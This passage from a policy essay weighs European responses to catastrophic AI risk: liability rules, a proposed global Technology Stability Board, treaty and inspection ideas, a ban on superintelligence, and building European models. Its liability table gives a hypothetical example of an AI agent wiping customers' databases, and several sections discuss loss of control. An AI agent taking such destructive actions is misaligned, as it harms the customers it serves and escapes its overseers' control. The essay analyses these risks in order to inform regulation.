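The threat of lawsuits makes companies careful only if they can pay the damages. Suppose a company worth €50 billion has developed an AI model, Osprey, but not yet released it, and would always have to pay for any damage the company causes.

| Accident | Chance per year | Damage | Expected damage per year | Expected payment per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
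| An agent wipes customers' databases | 1 in 100 | €1bn | €10m | €10m |
| A global disaster | 1 in 1,000 | €10tn | €10bn | €50m |

In the first row, the company has exactly the right incentive, because it saves as much as its customers do by preventing the accident. In the second row, the company can lose at most the €50 billion it is worth, so it expects to pay only one two-hundredth of the damage. As with a fine after the event, that is too little to make it worthwhile for the company to buy safeguards costing €150 million a year.

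Compulsory insurance helps with medium-sized accidents, because insurers have their own reasons to inspect a company's precautions. But no insurer could pay €10 trillion. A more promising remedy would be to charge companies far more than the actual damage for small accidents that could have ended much worse. A company that expected one such accident every ten years, and had to pay €2 billion each time, would face an expected cost of €200 million a year. Safeguards against a catastrophe would then be worth buying if they also prevented these smaller accidents. Most European courts award only compensation, so legislators would have to depart from a well-established principle.

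Even ordinary liability could reduce the risk of disaster if large and small accidents have the same causes, such as a misconfigured test environment. Lawsuits might also reveal internal documents that the AI Office did not think to request. But liability cannot replace rules that apply before damage occurs, and the case for it is weakest for the scenario that people at FLI fear most.

### A Technology Stability Board or a treaty

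The Commission and European courts have little power over a model that stays in California or China. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called for a global "technology stability" body in September 2026. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The organisations behind the November letter support the idea.

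The model for the proposed AI board is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis. It monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations, but cannot force any country to follow them. A similar board for AI would not need a treaty, so governments could create it quickly. It could share test methods and warnings between countries whose regulators now depend on a few companies for information. It could not block the release of an AI system itself, so a member government would have to do so. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called the board more urgent than before but did not say whether it would definitely be created.

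Some MEPs want binding rules. In the October debate, Sergey Lagodinsky proposed an "AI restraint treaty", much like arms control agreements, that would include the United States and China. Voss suggested inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market. The Parliament's November resolution also took nuclear non-proliferation as its model.

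The comparison with nuclear inspection is only partly apt. Nuclear inspectors look for material that is hard to produce and gives off radiation, whereas a trained model fits on a few hard drives. AI inspectors could more easily monitor the large computing centres where companies train models. They would then know that someone had trained a powerful model, but not where every copy had gone.

Twenty-two political leaders, including Ursula von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called in September for compulsory testing and asked UN members to consider a new institution. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models crossed defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not listed as signatories.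 Most of the major developers are based in those four countries.

The EU hopes that the American midterm elections have made a global agreement more likely. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. It may take longer than she hopes, because the president still conducts treaty negotiations and the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority.

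Maxime Fournes, head of the campaign group PauseAI, argues that Europe should go ahead anyway. In PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, he points to the Paris climate agreement, which countries concluded after years of American resistance, and says a framework must be ready when the US government changes. This is a good reason to draft an agreement now. But emissions cuts by half the world would help the climate at once, whereas restraining AI developers in only half the world would still leave the other half able to build a single model that causes the disaster.

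### Stopping the most dangerous development

In October 2025 FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The proposed prohibition has no fixed end date, whereas in 2023 FLI asked for a pause of at least six months. It also goes much further than FLI's 2022 request that MEPs apply Article 15, on accuracy and robustness.

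PauseAI took a similar demand to the European Parliament in February 2026. Fournes told MEPs that the AI Act was important but "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence. Saskia Bricmont, a Green MEP, saw momentum towards a moratorium, and Benifei said loss of control was a real threat. PauseAI described the meeting as friendly but did not report that any MEP promised to propose a ban.

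A ban on superintelligence would impose a common limit on providers, whereas the Code of Practice lets them choose their own. It would also cover models that developers never meant to sell. But nobody can measure whether a system is superintelligent before it exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the concept makes sense. Legislators would have to ban something easier to check, such as training above a certain amount of computation, and lower that threshold as methods improved.

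Fournes thinks Europe can enforce restraint. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which contain optics made by Zeiss in Germany. This gives Europe real leverage, but it works slowly, because withholding new machines would not switch off the chips that companies already own. Chip factories also use the same machines to make processors for phones and hospitals. Europe would bear some of the economic losses too. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that European technology shares fell by about 2%, with ASML among the hardest hit, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower progress.

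Critics also dispute how large the risk is. Russell told the MEPs that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10 to 50%. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls such figures a "gut vibe check", according to CityNews. He is right that nobody has calculated them, and Russell's "most experts" is hard to reconcile with the International AI Safety Report, which found that opinions vary greatly. But the case for a ban does not depend on the exact number. PauseAI puts the probability of a nuclear plant meltdown at about one in ten million, and even a 1% chance of extinction would be 100,000 times as high.

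A harder problem is that a halt in some countries may only help developers elsewhere. Amodei himself argues that any slowdown among companies in democratic countries cannot exceed America's lead over China. Supporters of a halt want everyone to stop, but that would require the same American and Chinese consent as a treaty, and both countries would have to give up much more.

### Influence through European models

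According to Soares, Kokalari argued in the October debate that Europe can influence the world's AI rules only if it is also a leader in building the technology. She presumably thinks that a continent that only buys AI lacks the expertise to write good rules and has nothing to bargain with.

This argument gained force in 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, even those working on the models. The European AI Forum, an industry group, concluded that people who do not control AI "will be controlled by it". Semafor's *Europe should build AI* says Mistral is the only European company anywhere near the frontier. It both takes the risk of extinction seriously and calls for Europe to develop a safe AI industry.

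In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, asked EU leaders for binding cuts to red tape and a dedicated AI budget for 2028 to 2034. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) lists their other priorities, including paying for research institutes and keeping start-ups from moving to America for funding. They mostly want money, computing power and talent. Weakening the rules on systemic risk would bring Europe none of these, because those rules mainly burden American companies.

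Kokalari also underrates the influence Europe has without a leading developer. American companies signed the Code of Practice because they wanted European customers, and ASML's machines give Europe leverage whether or not Mistral catches up. A successful European company can also make its own government less willing to regulate. France and Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023 largely to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. If Mistral reached the frontier, the EU would have more influence in negotiations but might be less willing to use it to push for restraint.

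*AI Preparedness*, by the think tank CFG, argues that Europe could instead seek influence through safety research. Technical credibility, it argues, requires real research capability and gives Europe more say over global standards. In September Canada and Germany announced that they would invest up to $300 million in safe AI development by LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to design a new kind of AI that is trustworthy from the start. That is less than 1% of the €30 billion that von der Leyen expects for Europe's AI factories and gigafactories.
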